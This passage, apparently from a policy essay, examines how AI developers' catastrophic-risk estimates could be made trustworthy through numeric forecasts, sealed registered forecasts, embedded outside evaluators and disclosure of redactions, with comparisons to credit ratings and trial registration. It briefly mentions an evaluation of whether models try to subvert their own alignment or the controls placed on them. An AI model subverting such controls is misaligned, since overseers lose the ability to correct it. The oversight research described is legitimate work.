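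AI developers could have similar reasons to overstate danger. A company that has just had an incident may fear being blamed for another much more than it fears raising a false alarm. A reputation for building dangerous models can also make the models seem powerful. Readers therefore cannot assume that a company believes the risk is at least as high as its published estimate.

Credit ratings provide evidence of pressure in the other direction. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied the period when this arrangement began. Moody's started charging borrowers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. During those years S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose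 to match Moody's. The rise was concentrated among bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality.

Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond rules out many other explanations, but it doesn't show which ratings were accurate, and S&P might have been too strict before 1974. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides evidence about accuracy from 916 CDOs, which are investments built from bundles of debt. A leading agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a CDO than its main model supported. CDOs with larger upward adjustments later had more severe downgrades.

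A developer that rates its own model has a more direct conflict of interest than an agency paid by a client. But it would suffer more from a wrong rating, since a catastrophe caused by its model could destroy the company. That risk should make its executives want accurate estimates for their own use, though it gives them less reason to publish those estimates.

### Why vague wording is attractive

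Scoring works only if someone can calculate the gap between r and the outcome. When a developer writes "low" without defining it, nobody can calculate that gap, so k is close to zero. The developer then has an incentive to choose the mildest wording that is not obviously false.

An honest developer has reasons to be vague too. About one in 20 of the risks it correctly puts at 5% will happen, and journalists may then treat the estimate as a blunder. And if other developers understate their risks, readers who learn to add a point to every published probability will read an honest 5% as 6%. Vague wording is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding something. Reviewers also use it, as METR did when it called crossing the threshold "plausible".

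A scorekeeper could discourage vagueness by announcing in advance what probability it will assign to any undefined term. In the Illinois experiment, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33% when the sentence gave no numbers. A developer that thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening can expect a Brier score of about 0.048 if it states that number. If it writes "very unlikely" and the scorekeeper enters 33%, it can expect 0.126. A developer that cared about its record would prefer to publish the number, or at least a range.

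METR gave such a range for a finding that was also very uncertain. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in October thought the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed that the team was not unanimous. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development at around twice the speed of a year earlier. News summaries may often drop the range, but readers can still find it in the original.

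### Registered forecasts and outside scorekeepers

A company's forecast is easier to trust if nobody can use it for marketing. Before testing starts, each assessor could send an outside body a probability forecast for each planned test. The body would record the date and keep the forecasts sealed until the tests were complete and the company had decided whether to release the model. Customers could not react to forecasts they had not seen, so the assessors would have much less reason to misstate their confidence.

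The outside body could then compare the sealed forecasts with what the company published. If ten assessors gave a failure a median probability of 9% and the company published 4%, readers would see the gap without waiting for thousands of outcomes. The company might have a good reason for the difference, such as later evidence, but it would have to explain that reason.

Medical research shows how much difference registration might make. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of 25 later trials did, after researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance. Registration probably does not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over the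 period and effective new treatments may have become harder to find. But it does stop researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing which one looks best. Developers can make a similar choice when they decide which test results to emphasise.

A register can fail in several ways. A developer could run the tests privately and then submit the results as forecasts, so outsiders should write at least some of the tests. It could also register many forecasts and publicise only the successful ones, so the outside body has to publish the complete list. Assessors may worry that their managers will read their answers, a worry the body could reduce by releasing only the median and spread of those answers.

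Confidential claims can still be scored. A scorekeeper with access to them could publish the number of claims, the calibration at each level of confidence, and the average score without revealing the claims themselves. Readers would have to trust the scorekeeper, but they could learn how much weight to give the company's next claim of 90% confidence.

A developer should not be able to choose its reviewers after seeing their opinions. Suppose five reviewers independently estimate a risk, and their estimates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the five will average about 6.5%. A developer that published only the lowest would understate the risk by about a third, even though every reviewer was honest. To prevent this, it could appoint reviewers before they form a view and agree to publish every review it commissions.

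### What evaluators may see and publish

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR and argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

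OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The table compares the terms of these two projects with those of METR's latest reviews of Anthropic.

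| Review | Access | What the developer can withhold | What the evaluator can disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic had these rights and made no redactions |
| METR on Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
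| Apollo Research on OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Confidential information, including evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce on OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI declined and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because a redaction is evidence. Suppose a developer redacts 30% of reassuring evidence and 60% of worrying evidence, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular item is worrying. If the reader learns that the developer redacted the item, they should raise their estimate to 33%, a correction they couldn't make without knowing about the redaction.

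Disclosure does not replace the evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions in METR's November assessment made it harder to check. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. That may be sincere, but the reason applies most strongly when research is accelerating fast, which is when the public most needs the evidence.

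*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for Apollo, which do not allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. The restriction on publishing these discussions matters for calibration because talking to employees is one of the best ways to find out whether they are less confident than the published report implies. A researcher who privately puts a risk at 20% may not have recorded that estimate anywhere.

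Critics wanted much broader access. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators, but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

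Transluce cannot publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, which may include the company's most capable, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could score OpenAI's forecasts about unreleased models and publish only the totals. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay does little damage to a calibration record if the forecasts are reliably dated, but it can leave customers without a warning while they decide whether to use a model.

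Evaluators have incentives too, since one that hopes for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It also cites METR's own disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR did publicly question Anthropic's threshold judgement in November despite having access, but that is weaker evidence that it would speak out if it thought Anthropic should stop a profitable release. Transluce reduces one source of pressure by taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for more access.

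### What the law requires, and how liability affects numbers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require developers to give a probability or state their confidence. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe the nature of the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

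The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, they must explain uncertainties about how people will use the model and the conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. But they can give estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", instead of numerical ranges. A signatory can therefore comply without making a forecast that anyone could score, and the public may see only a summary of its report.

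Legal penalties affect both k and b. SB 53's ban on misleading statements raises k, because it penalises a gap between what a company knows and what it publishes. But the maximum fine is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and "low" would be much harder for a prosecutor to prove false than "1%". Lawsuits over harm can raise b, because a stated probability shows that the company knew about the danger. US courts sometimes judge negligence by whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A developer that had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss would look negligent for refusing a $5 million safeguard that would have prevented it. Concealing a known danger can also create liability, so a company's lawyers may not always prefer silence.

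Experiments with mock jurors give companies some reason to worry. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, found that jurors did not reward a company for analysing the costs and benefits of a safety measure in advance, and tended to punish it more. The companies in those cases had weighed money against lives, which may have angered jurors more than a probability alone would.

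Greater legal liability made credit rating agencies more cautious but not more accurate. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability for ratings quoted in bond sale documents. The main agencies quickly refused to let borrowers quote their ratings, and the US securities regulator had to waive a rule requiring ratings in those documents so that some sales could continue. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies then issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative.

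Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting honest probability estimates. SB 53 already exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Sealed forecasts from the company's own assessors would be good evidence of both, since they would show what the company believed before anyone knew the outcome. A law could explicitly protect probabilities registered this way, but not undefined terms such as "low", which would give developers' lawyers a reason to ask for a number.
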